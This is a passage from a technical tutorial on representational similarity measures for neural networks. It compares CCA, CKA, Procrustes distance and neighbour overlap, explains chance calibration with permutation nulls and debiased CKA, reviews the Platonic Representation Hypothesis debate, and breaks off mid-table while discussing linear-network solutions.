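Only mean CCA puts C closer to A than B is. To see why, let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the directions in the two layers, as patterns of length one over the inputs, and $\sigma_i$ and $\tau_j$ their singular values. Kornblith and colleagues show that the mean squared correlation and linear CKA are

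$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sum_{i,j}\sigma_i^2\tau_j^2\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}\sqrt{\sum_j\tau_j^4}}.$$

CCA and CKA both add up the same overlaps between directions. CCA weights them equally because its formula doesn't include singular values, while CKA multiplies each overlap by the variances of both directions. Procrustes favors high-variance directions more than CCA does but less than CKA does. When two layers share the same directions, Procrustes adds up $\sigma_i\tau_i$, whereas CKA adds up $\sigma_i^2\tau_i^2$.

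When we compare layer A with itself, CCA weights the strong direction and the label direction equally. Procrustes weights the strong direction 100 times as much as the label direction, and CKA 10,000 times as much. The label direction contributes 33% of the total in CCA, 1% in Procrustes and 0.01% in CKA. Procrustes is much closer to CKA than to CCA in this example, and few people would take a Procrustes distance of 0.02, on a scale up to 2, as a warning.

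Cloos and colleagues derived the same rule for a direction replaced by noise of equal variance. The replacement lowers CKA by an amount that grows with the square of the direction's variance, and lowers normalised Bures similarity in proportion to the variance. Their measurements on five sets of monkey recordings matched these predictions. They also adjusted artificial data to reach chosen pairs of scores against one of those datasets, and found that a high angular Procrustes score always came with a high CKA, but not the reverse.

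The right weighting depends on what the low-variance directions contain. If they are noise, CCA gives noise as much influence as signal, so two layers that match only in their noise can score as well as two that match only in their signal. This is one of Kornblith and colleagues' main objections to CCA. They found that networks trained from different seeds share mostly their highest-variance directions. In the 64-neuron last hidden layer of one CIFAR-10 classifier, the shared part had roughly 10 dimensions, the same as the number of classes. But a low-variance direction can still matter, because the next layer can multiply it by a large weight, and the activations alone don't show whether it does.

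*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) explains the difference between linear CKA and the mean squared CCA correlation in terms of linear readouts. Both scores can be computed by choosing a target value for every input, fitting a linear readout of that target to each layer, and taking the inner product of the two readouts' outputs, averaged over random targets and normalised. The result is linear CKA if the fit penalises large weights, and the mean squared CCA correlation if it penalises large outputs. A direction along which a layer's activations vary little needs large weights to produce a strong output, so a readout with penalised weights barely uses it.

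The random targets assign unrelated values to different inputs, and most of them are nothing anyone would want to predict. The average can be high even when a layer's readout fails completely on the one target that matters, as layer B's does on cats and dogs. Harvey and colleagues point out that one can use a chosen target instead of the average. If the target is the cat-or-dog label, the inner product for A and B is zero. Harvey and colleagues also prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between the readouts, provided that both are normalised in the same way. The converse can fail when the layers differ in many dimensions at once. Layers A and B have a small Procrustes distance, so their readouts differ little on average, but the guarantee doesn't cover individual targets.

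### What each score treats as the same

The table lists which changes leave each score the same, and therefore which representations count as the same under that score. The entries hold when the columns are centered and, for Procrustes distance, each matrix is also divided by its Frobenius norm.

| Score | Any invertible linear map | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Assumption about sameness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
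| Mean CCA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | What matters is which patterns a linear readout can reach, however weak they are. |
| SVCCA | Unchanged only if the same directions are kept | Unchanged | Unchanged | The same, but the weakest directions are noise. |
| PWCCA | Can change | Can change | Unchanged | Patterns matter in proportion to how strongly one layer's neurons follow them. |
| Linear CKA | Can change | Unchanged | Unchanged | The arrangement of the inputs matters, mainly along the strongest directions. |
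| Procrustes distance | Can change | Unchanged | Unchanged | The arrangement matters, with less emphasis on the strongest directions. |
| Neighbour overlap | Can change | Unchanged | Unchanged | Only which inputs are close together matters. |

Unusually, PWCCA depends on the individual neurons. A direction of strength 10 that lies along a single neuron gets a weight of 10, but if a rotation spreads it equally over two neurons, the weight becomes 7.07 + 7.07 = 14.1. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the score, because each weight is a sum over neurons, although Klabunde and colleagues list PWCCA as sensitive to their order. Applying an invertible map only to the layer that doesn't supply the weights also leaves the score unchanged.

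CKA and normalised Procrustes distance both equal 1 exactly when one layer is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. They differ only in how they score imperfect matches, which include nearly all real comparisons. Almudévar and Ortega argue more generally that the changes a score ignores determine which family of readouts it suits. Mean CCA suits a next layer that can use any weights, while CKA and Procrustes suit one in which large weights are penalised or unlikely.

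### Choosing the layer

"The sixth layer" of a modern network can mean several different matrices. Each sublayer of a transformer, the design behind current language models, performs several operations in turn, and activations can be recorded after any of them. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten translation models from different seeds and tested how often each of 12 sublayers was most similar to its counterpart in another model. With linear CKA, this happened 96% of the time for activations taken after a rescaling step early in the sublayer, but only 74% of the time for those taken after the residual connection, where the sublayer adds its result to its input. With PWCCA, the rates were 89% and 87% at the same points. In an image network with residual connections, activations taken after those connections resembled one another, but those inside the blocks didn't. Comparing activations from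 inside a block in one network with activations from after a block in another may therefore give a low score just because of where they were recorded.

Layers in networks of different depths have no obvious counterparts, so researchers often compare every layer with every other and report the best match. The highest of many scores will be higher than a typical one even if no two layers correspond. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested whether best matches identify the right kind of network. They treated one network as an unknown brain and included a network of the same architecture among the candidates. When they scored candidates by how well a linear map predicted the unknown network's neurons, the best match for several layers was a network of a different architecture. CKA ranked the right architecture first in the cases they tested, but some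 other architectures scored nearly as high. Choosing the pair of layers in advance or publishing the full grid of scores is safer.

### Choosing the token position

A language model produces one set of activations per token, so a matrix can have a row for every token or for every text. With a row for every token, both models must split the text the same way. If one model treats "unhappy" as one token and the other as two, every later row is matched with the wrong token.

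If each row represents one text, the researcher has to choose which token position to take the activations from. Most current language models compute a token's activations from that token and the ones before it, so only the last position can reflect the whole text. If every prompt starts with the same special token, the activations at the first position are identical for all prompts, and centering turns them into zeros. Ending every prompt with the same instruction causes a milder problem at the last position, because much of what the layer encodes there may concern the instruction.

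Mixing token positions in one matrix can also inflate CKA. If the first token of every text has much larger activations than the rest, the difference between first tokens and all others becomes the strongest direction in the matrix. Any two models with this property will then have high CKA, however they represent the remaining tokens. Recomputing the score without the first tokens is a quick way to check for this.

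### Choosing how to pool

Pooling replaces several sets of activations with their average. Averaging over tokens gives one row per text even when models split the text differently, but it can discard information the comparison needs. In a layer that represents each word separately, regardless of position, "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor" have the same average. Two models that handle word order differently, as the BERT copies did on HANS, could therefore look identical after pooling.

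The same question arises for image networks, because a convolutional layer applies each filter at many positions in the image. Suppose a layer applies 64 filters at each position in an 8 by 8 grid.

- Flattening turns each image into a row of 4,096 numbers. The score then tests whether the networks respond to the same things in the same places, and shifting one network's grid by one place can lower it.
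- Averaging over the grid leaves 64 numbers per image and ignores where things are.
- Treating each place as its own row keeps the width at 64 and multiplies the number of rows by 64, but both networks need matching grids.

Flattening activations and pooling them can give different scores for the same two layers, so scores computed in these two ways shouldn't be compared with each other.

### Choosing the number of inputs

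Scores that are unchanged by every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between layers when there are too few inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a score gives the same result for every layer that has at least as many neurons as there are inputs and whose activations are linearly independent across inputs. This is because some linear map can turn any such layer's activation matrix into any other's. Centering removes one dimension, so the activations for the four inputs in the example can span at most three. Any two three-neuron layers that span all three would have a mean CCA of 1.

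Real layers easily reach this limit. For the AlexNet layer with 4,096 neurons and a thousand photographs, CCA will normally find 999 perfect correlations between any two networks, trained or not. Mean CCA is then 0.24 if one divides by the number of neurons and 1 if one divides by the number of directions in use, regardless of what the networks compute.

CKA and Procrustes distance don't fail in this way, but small samples still make unrelated layers look similar, so both measures need a correction for chance. Extra rows help less if they aren't independent. The 75,804 tokens in the translation experiment came from 3,000 sentences, and tokens in the same sentence share a context. A confidence interval for such a score should therefore come from resampling whole sentences.

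## How to correct a score for chance and for the choice of inputs

Layers A and B in the previous section have a linear CKA of 0.9999 on four inputs. Shuffling the rows of B, so that matching rows no longer come from the same input, shows what chance alone could produce. Of the 24 possible orders, 8 (including the original) give 0.9999 and the other 16 give 0.01, for an average of 0.34. With so few inputs, an almost perfect score is weak evidence that the layers have anything in common.

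### Why unrelated layers score above zero

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a formula for the average of linear CKA over all shuffles of $n$ inputs:

$$\text{average shuffled CKA} = \frac{\sqrt{r_X\, r_Y}}{n-1}, \qquad r = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the centered representation, and $r$ is its effective dimension. The effective dimension is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and 50 if the variance is spread evenly over 50 directions. It is 1.04 for layer A and 1 for layer B, which gives the 0.34 above.

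The chance level therefore rises with the effective dimension and falls with the number of inputs. For two layers of pure random noise with $d$ neurons each, the formula gives roughly $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.5 when there are as many inputs as neurons and 0.89 when there are eight times as many neurons as inputs. Trained layers concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so their chance level is lower. It still differs between networks, so a wider network can score higher just because its chance level is higher.

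Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found the same inflation in Procrustes and CCA-based scores when they compared layers of independent noise. By contrast, nearest-neighbour overlap with $k$ neighbours and $n$ inputs has a chance level of $k/(n-1)$ regardless of the number of neurons, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

Searching for the best layer raises the chance level further, especially in deeper networks. Gröger and colleagues simulated networks whose layers contained only noise, and the best CKA was higher for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two. Testing each pair of layers separately at a 5% error rate doesn't solve this, because a 12-layer network and a 24-layer network form 288 pairs, and about 14 would pass on average even if none corresponded.

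### The permutation null, step by step

A permutation null is the set of scores produced by shuffling the inputs. Gröger and colleagues use it to correct any similarity score.

1. Fix the whole procedure that produces the reported number, including the preprocessing and any search for the best layer. Run it on the correctly matched inputs to get the observed score $s$.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one of the networks. If the procedure covers several layers, apply the same shuffle to all of them.
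3. Run the whole procedure again and record the score. Repeat with new shuffles until there are $K$ shuffled scores. Gröger and colleagues use 200 in their simulations.
4. Sort all $K+1$ scores, including the observed one, from lowest to highest. For a 5% error rate, the threshold $\tau$ is the score in position $0.95(K+1)$, rounded up. With 200 shuffles this is the 191st of 201.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as $s$, add one, and divide by $K+1$. The result is the p-value. With 200 shuffles it can't fall below 1/201, or about 0.005.
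6. Compute the calibrated score, which for a score with a maximum of 1 is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right).$$

If one pair of layers scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and another scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.05, their calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.26. The second pair therefore has the stronger correspondence relative to chance, despite its lower raw score.

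A calibrated score of 0 means that the data don't show a correspondence, not that the networks differ. Layers A and B get 0 because a third of all orders match their observed score, and more inputs might change that result. A positive score shows only that the pairing of inputs matters in some way. Given enough photographs, two networks could get a positive score even if all they had in common was that both distinguished bright photographs from dark ones.

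The test also assumes that the inputs would be interchangeable if the networks were unrelated. Tokens from the same sentence and frames from the same video break this assumption. Gröger and colleagues say that such data require restricted shuffles that preserve the groups.

### Biased and debiased CKA

For CKA, one can remove most of the chance level without shuffling. The diagonal of a Gram matrix contains each input's inner product with itself, which is never negative. Two unrelated Gram matrices therefore resemble each other along the diagonal, and this raises the ordinary (biased) CKA score.

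Debiased CKA sets both diagonals to zero and then centers the remaining entries with a formula that allows for the gap. If $r_i$ is now the sum of row $i$ after zeroing the diagonal, and $t$ is the sum of the whole matrix, each off-diagonal entry becomes

$$\tilde K_{ij} = K_{ij} - \frac{r_i + r_j}{n-2} + \frac{t}{(n-1)(n-2)}.$$

The score is the cosine between the two adjusted matrices. It can range from −1 to 1, and it averages exactly zero over all shuffles. For layers A and B, the 8 orders that gave a biased CKA of 0.9999 give a debiased CKA of 1, and the other 16 give −0.5. These scores average zero, but four inputs are still too few to distinguish the original order from chance. Shi and colleagues show that the typical size of a shuffled score is $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$, which is 0.71 for four inputs and 0.0014 for 1,024.

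Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, give a practical reason to prefer debiased CKA. They compared a language model's activations, recorded as it wrote about image captions, with an image model's representations of the images. Biased CKA rose when they added random noise to the language model's activations, and also when they shuffled the pairs of captions and images. Debiased CKA didn't rise in either case. Noise spreads variance over more directions, which raises the effective dimension and, by the formula above, the chance level of biased CKA. A researcher using biased CKA could therefore damage a representation and conclude that it had become a better match.

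Debiasing doesn't correct for a search over layers, so the search still needs a permutation null. Debiased CKA is also still insensitive to low-variance directions, such as the one that encodes the label in layer A.

### Centered kernel distance

Debiased CKA is not strictly unbiased. An estimator is unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the value that unlimited data would give. CKA divides one estimated quantity by others, and the ratio can be off on average even if each estimate is unbiased. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for squared Procrustes distance when both inputs and neurons are samples from a larger population. They point out that a zero point found by resampling doesn't remove this bias.

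They study a distance that avoids the division. Divide each centered Gram matrix by the number of neurons and call the results $\bar K$ and $\bar H$. Then

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2 = \|\bar K\|^2 + \|\bar H\|^2 - 2\langle \bar K, \bar H\rangle,$$

where the norms and inner product are averages over pairs of inputs. The unbiased estimator leaves out every term in which an input or a neuron meets itself.

The variance of this estimator is at most a constant times $\mathrm{CKD}^2\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the reciprocals of the number of inputs and of each network's number of neurons. With 1,000 inputs and 50 neurons per network, $\varepsilon$ is 0.041. Doubling the neurons reduces it to 0.021, while doubling the inputs reduces it only to 0.0405. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend roughly equal numbers of inputs and neurons, which matters most for brain recordings,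 where neurons are scarce. The rate at which the bound shrinks doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are. They checked this rate on trained image networks and on recordings from monkeys.

Unlike CKA, the distance has the drawback of depending on the scale of the activations. If we double every activation in one of two identical layers, CKA stays at 1 but the distance is no longer zero. Xiong and colleagues don't present the distance as a better score in general, and someone who considers scale irrelevant would still want a normalised score.

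### Do capable models converge?

The most prominent claim that depends on these corrections is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. The evidence was that larger language models were more similar to vision models. But larger models also tend to be wider and deeper, and both width and depth inflate raw similarity scores.

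Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with a permutation null. They used 1,024 pairs of images and texts from Wikipedia and 204 pairs of models, drawn from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families of language models and five families of vision models. For each pair of models they took the highest score over all pairs of layers, as the original study had, and calibrated that maximum. They then measured how strongly the scores rose with the language models' performance.

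| Score | Correlation with performance, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that convergence in global structure largely disappears after calibration, while agreement on which inputs are close together remains. They call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The agreement did not extend to how close those inputs are, since a version of CKA that considers only short distances showed no similarity above chance.

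In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore tested a global measure that ignores distances. For each model they built a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs, and counted the links that two models share. This overlap also rose with capability after calibration. The trend weakened when they counted only shared links of similar length, as it did when they counted only shared neighbours at similar distances. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

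However, their requirement for distances quickly becomes strict. A shared link whose normalised lengths differ by 10% gets 91% of full credit at the most tolerant setting, but less than 0.01% at the setting they call moderate. So some of the weakening may come from small differences that few people would care about.

Shi and colleagues question whether the spanning tree is a global measure. The tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Across 136 pairs of vision and language models, these links made up about 88% of those shared between trees. Tree overlap therefore mostly repeats nearest-neighbour overlap with $k=1$. The number of other shared links exceeded chance, but no trend with model size was established.

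They also found that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend. The layer pair with the highest chance level sets the threshold, even if a different pair produced the best score. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large model's is 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30. Calibration turns these into 0.22 and 0.14, so the large model now scores lower. This correction is too harsh if the large model's best pair has a low chance level and another pair sets the threshold.

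Shi and colleagues measured how closely the best CKA followed model size within four families of language models. A trend of 1 means the score rises with every increase in size, and −1 means it falls with every increase. The values are averages over vision models.

| Language models | Trend in raw CKA | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1, 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
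| OpenLLaMA, 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

At a fixed middle or final layer, the trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families. The trends in debiased CKA and neighbour overlap changed by at most 0.06, even for the maximum. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA comparisons each include only three model sizes, so some of these trends rest on very little data. Still, they show that the correction may be partly responsible for the loss of the CKA trend. Shi and colleagues consider global convergence an open question.

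Neighbour overlap is also an unsafe fallback, because it can depend heavily on preprocessing. Shi and colleagues usually followed the original study in clipping extreme activations before scaling each input's activations to length one. With clipping, the trend across the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models was 0.84 in neighbour overlap and 0.70 in CKA. Without it, the trends were −0.92 and −1.00. A calibrated score is not enough to support a conclusion about convergence if changing one preprocessing step reverses that conclusion.

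The overlap score also depends on the number of inputs. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that neighbour overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on much larger sets of inputs unless $k$ grows in proportion, and concluded that the shared structure is coarse. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to a change in what the score measures. With more inputs, a photograph's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the score tests finer distinctions. When they increased the number of photographs from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but the level expected by chance fell faster, so the ratio of overlap to chance rose from about 2 to about 14.

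The drop still depends on which models are compared. For copies of one small language model trained from different seeds, the overlap hardly changed as the set grew. These copies thus agree on fine distinctions about as well as on coarse ones, whereas vision models and language models agree less well with each other on the fine ones.

Some of the agreement may also have a cause other than capability. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained identical networks on separate noisy datasets and measured how well neighbours in one network predicted neighbours in the other. Agreement rose as the noise fell, but networks that generalised better didn't always agree more. As the amount of training data increased, agreement first fell and then rose, and was lowest near the dataset size at which the network could just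 fit its training data.

### How the inputs shape the score

A permutation null removes similarity that would arise for any pairing of inputs, but not similarity that comes from an obvious division among them. Suppose two layers are compared on 2,000 photographs, half of dogs and half of trucks. In each layer, the difference between dogs and trucks accounts for half of the variance, and the other half is spread evenly over 100 directions unrelated to those in the other layer. Linear CKA is about 0.99, because squaring the variances gives the dog-truck direction nearly all the weight.

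Shuffling all the photographs mixes dogs with trucks, so the shuffled scores are close to zero and the calibrated score is still about 0.99. Two further comparisons show that the networks share only the distinction between dogs and trucks, which almost any trained image classifier would make. If we shuffle the dogs and trucks separately, every shuffled score is also about 0.99 and the calibrated score drops to about zero. If we use only the dogs, debiased CKA is about zero as well. Either comparison is worth adding whenever the inputs fall into obvious groups, such as several languages or a mixture of prose and computer code.

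A ranking of models by similarity on one set of inputs may not hold on another. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Drives the Consistency of Representational Similarity across Datasets*, compared vision models on many image datasets. Relative similarities were more consistent across datasets for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, than for image classifiers or models trained on images with captions. If classifier A is more similar to B than to C on one dataset, that is therefore only limited evidence that the same will be true on another.

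### When the inputs are symmetric

The choice of inputs can also make a score too low. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) consider networks that encode a direction on a circle. Each network has four neurons, whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. A neuron responds most strongly to its preferred direction and not at all to directions 90 degrees or more away. The whole set of preferred directions can be rotated by any angle.

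If the neurons' preferred directions are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, inputs at those angles each activate a single neuron, and no two inputs activate the same one. If we turn all the preferred directions by 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons and shares one with the input on either side. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly from both versions, yet their linear CKA on these four inputs is only 0.82. Rotating the activations would not change CKA, but turning the preferred directions by 45 degrees does not rotate the activations.

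Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in trained networks. They trained 1,000 small networks to reconstruct 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. The more two networks' starting angles differed, the lower their CKA was (correlation of −0.91). The starting angle had no clear relation to how well a network reconstructed the images.

The effect shrinks when many neurons with broad responses cover the circle. In the simplest model, the similarity between two inputs can vary by up to 0.5 with four neurons but only by about 0.02 with 16. More neurons don't always shrink the effect, because training sometimes aligned 15 neurons into four groups or silenced all but four. The two versions are equivalent only for tasks that treat every angle alike. If upright images have a special meaning, the difference between the versions may affect behaviour.

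When we know the symmetry, we can correct for it by giving the second network rotated copies of the inputs, computing the score for each rotation and taking the best. In the four-neuron example, a rotation of 45 degrees brings CKA back to 1. The permutation null then has to include the same search over rotations, just as it would include a search over layers. Often, though, nobody knows which symmetries the data contain.

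### What to report beside a score

- The source and number of the inputs, the groups they fall into, and the score within the largest groups.
- The layers, token positions and pooling, and whether the researcher chose them before seeing any scores. After a search, give the number of layer pairs and the full grid of scores.
- Every preprocessing step, with the score recomputed without any clipping or rescaling that isn't essential.
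- The exact version of the score, such as biased or debiased CKA. For neighbour overlap, give both $k$ and $k$ as a share of the inputs.
- The raw score, the average shuffled score, the threshold, the calibrated score and the p-value, along with the number of shuffles and what was allowed to trade places. With many pairs of models, correct the p-values for the number of tests.
- A confidence interval from resampling inputs, or whole groups of inputs if they aren't independent.
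- The same score for copies of one network trained from different seeds, and for an untrained network, on the same inputs.
- The score on at least one other dataset, especially when the claim is that one pair of networks is more alike than another.

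## How scores and outputs come apart

Even after correction for chance, a similarity score may not reflect whether two networks produce the same outputs. Examples with only a few numbers can be constructed in which two networks compute exactly the same function but have a score near zero, or have a perfect score but disagree on every input.

### A neuron that the next layer ignores

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the next layer gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. The second neuron never responds in the original network but responds strongly in a copy.

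| Input | Original layer | Copy | Result in the next layer, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 0 | 5, 50 | 5 |
| 2 | 5, 0 | 5, −50 | 5 |
| 3 | −5, 0 | −5, 50 | −5 |
| 4 | −5, 0 | −5, −50 | −5 |

The singular values are (10, 0) for the original and (10, 100) for the copy, so linear CKA is

$$\frac{10^2\times 10^2}{\sqrt{10^4}\,\sqrt{10^4+100^4}} = 0.01.$$

The networks agree on every possible input because the zero weight keeps the second neuron's activity from affecting the output. A less extreme second neuron still lowers CKA, to 0.71 if its activity is as strong as the first neuron's and to 0.24 if it is twice as strong. Debiasing the score or adding inputs doesn't remove this mismatch, since the extra activity is a real difference between the layers.

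Other scores have the same problem. The squared Procrustes distance is 1.80 out of a possible 2, and the nearest-neighbour overlap with $k=1$ is zero. Linear predictivity, the share of one layer's variance that a linear map from the other can reproduce, is 100% from the copy to the original but only 1% from the original to the copy.

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to solve a task differently from a reference network. If they had penalised CKA, a new network could have lowered its score by adding irrelevant activity while keeping the old solution. The same is true of representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two layers' tables of distances between inputs. They instead penalised how well the new network's activity predicted the reference network's, which irrelevant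 activity can't reduce.

### One moved input

A single unusual input can also bring CKA close to zero. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) start with two identical representations, shift some of the inputs in one copy by a distance $c$ in a fixed direction, and derive the limit of linear CKA as $c$ grows.

The simplest case is one moved input. Let $X$ be the centered representation of $n$ inputs, $x_i$ the row that moves and $v$ the direction, with length one. After centering, the altered copy is $X + c\,uv^\top$, where $u$ has the entry $1-1/n$ for the moved input and $-1/n$ for all the others. When $c$ is very large, the second term dominates and the copy's Gram matrix is close to $c^2uu^\top$. Each column of $X$ sums to zero, so $X^\top u = x_i$, and

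$$\mathrm{CKA} \;\to\; \frac{\|X^\top u\|^2}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|u\|^2} = \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\|x_i\|^2}{\|XX^\top\|_F}.$$

Now suppose $X$ has $d$ equally strong directions, each with singular value $\sigma$. Then $\|XX^\top\|_F = \sigma^2\sqrt d$, and the average squared length of a row is $d\sigma^2/n$. If the moved input started at that average length, the limit is $\sqrt d/(n-1)$, or about $\sqrt d/n$. For 100 directions and 1,000 inputs, this is 0.01.

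The other 999 inputs kept their positions relative to one another. Yet the chance formula in the previous section gives the same average score, 0.01, when the inputs are shuffled, because the copy's effective dimension has fallen to 1. If the moved input goes in a direction along which the layer didn't vary before, CKA falls to 0.5 only at about 13 times the typical distance from the centre, and to 0.1 at about 33 times.

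None of this has to affect the outputs. If the next layer's weights ignore the direction $v$, the network computes the same function as before. Moving an input parallel to the boundary between two classes also leaves it on the correct side. Davari and colleagues prove that one can even move a whole class in this way, without changing the boundary or the margin around it. If $S$ is the set of inputs that stay in place, $\rho$ its share of all inputs and $r$ the effective dimension of $X$, their general formula for the limit is

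$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{average of } x \text{ over } S\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt r.$$

One test used 20,000 artificial points, half from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions with a narrow gap between them. As one cube moved away from the other, CKA between the original and shifted points soon fell below 0.2 (the formula gives a limit of about 0.11). CKA with a Gaussian kernel also fell, unless the kernel was so narrow that it captured only very local relationships.

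The same thing happened in the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Moving one class parallel to the boundaries between classes lowered CKA to about zero, though the same linear classifier could still sort both the original and the moved version with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single photograph also lowered CKA, but only when it was moved much farther.

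Outliers also occur in ordinary networks. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few images with dominant activations. In that case the outliers raised the score because the layers shared them. Recomputing CKA without the inputs with the largest activations would detect either problem.

### Networks tuned to a chosen score

Researchers often compute CKA between every pair of layers in a network and draw conclusions from the resulting grid. Davari and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 classifier with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to match a grid of their choice while keeping its original outputs. Accuracy was 85.5% when they made all the layers as similar as possible and 85.4% when they made them as dissimilar as possible. They also made the grid resemble pictures, including a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with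 accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%.

The grids of wide networks have a distinctive block pattern, which other researchers had used to draw conclusions about width. In a more serious test, Davari and colleagues retrained three wide networks until their grids nearly matched that of a narrow network. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

They also looked at how the first classifier had reached its new scores. In the version with maximum similarity, a group of images from one class had moved away from the rest. This is the change their theorem describes, although the training goals didn't include it.

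These accuracies don't show that the outputs stayed the same, because classifiers with accuracies of 85.9% and 85.4% can disagree on 0.5% to 28.7% of images. The true rate is probably well below 28.7%, since one of the training goals was to preserve the outputs, but only in the zero-weight neuron example are the outputs exactly identical while the score is low.

Davari and colleagues say they don't want to discredit CKA, and that some of these changes may not arise in many applications. They urge particular caution when nobody knows how a model was trained, as is often the case with downloaded models.

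### Same representation, different outputs

The opposite error, a high similarity score for networks that disagree, is even easier to produce. The cat-and-dog classifiers with swapped labels had identical hidden layers and never agreed. Rotating a layer without adjusting the next layer's weights can also change the outputs while CKA stays at 1. In the two-neuron example from the first section, the outputs for the two images were 5 and −5. If the next layer keeps its original weights of 1 and −1, the rotated activations (3, 4) and (−4, 3) give −1 and −7 instead. A classifier that decides by sign would now put both images in the same class.

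*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) points out that if any similarity score is unaffected by a certain group of changes, applying one of them to a layer leaves the score perfect, but the network's error can vary greatly.

High scores at early layers are especially weak evidence of agreement, because much of the computation happens in later layers. Davari and colleagues compared three networks, one trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, one trained to memorise random labels, and one untrained. The early layers of these networks had fairly high CKA, even though their filters looked very different and the networks had learned nothing in common about the labels.

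### All the solutions of a linear network

These examples show that both errors are possible, but not how much freedom a hidden layer has once the task is fixed. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, answer this completely for a simple kind of network. It has two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, so it turns an input $x$ into the output

$$\hat y = W_2W_1x.$$

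The network computes a single linear map, $W_2W_1$, but it has a hidden layer, $h = W_1x$. A solution is any pair of weight matrices that minimizes squared error on the training data. The analysis assumes the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and the output.

As in the first section, an invertible linear change to the hidden layer leaves every output the same if the next layer's weights undo it. Here, we replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. This changes the hidden activations from $h$ to $Qh$ and the Gram matrix entry for two inputs from $h_i^\top h_j$ to $h_i^\top Q^\top Q h_j$. The entry stays the same if $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, but stretching generally changes it.

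Suppose a network with two hidden neurons must return its input unchanged, and the inputs are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Here are three solutions.

| Network | First layer multiplies the coordinates by | Second layer multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| First coordinate stretched | 10 and 1 | 0.1 and 1 |
| Second coordinate stretched | 1 and 10 | 1 and 0.1 |

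The two stretched networks compute the same function but have a linear CKA of 0.02. Both use all their neurons, so checking for neurons with zero outgoing weight wouldn't reveal the equivalence. Their mean CCA is 1, because invertible linear maps don't change CCA.

CCA doesn't ignore all of a hidden layer's freedom, though. The layer can represent or discard any variation in the training inputs that is irrelevant to the targets. If it represents this variation in directions that the readout uses, the readout can cancel it, provided that the layer also represents it in other directions. The layer can also respond in any way to directions along which the training inputs never vary, such as a pixel that is always black.

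Braun and colleagues compare four classes of solution, which differ in what they minimise in addition to the training error. (In the table, $X$ has one column per input.)

| Class | Also minimises | Gram matrix of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
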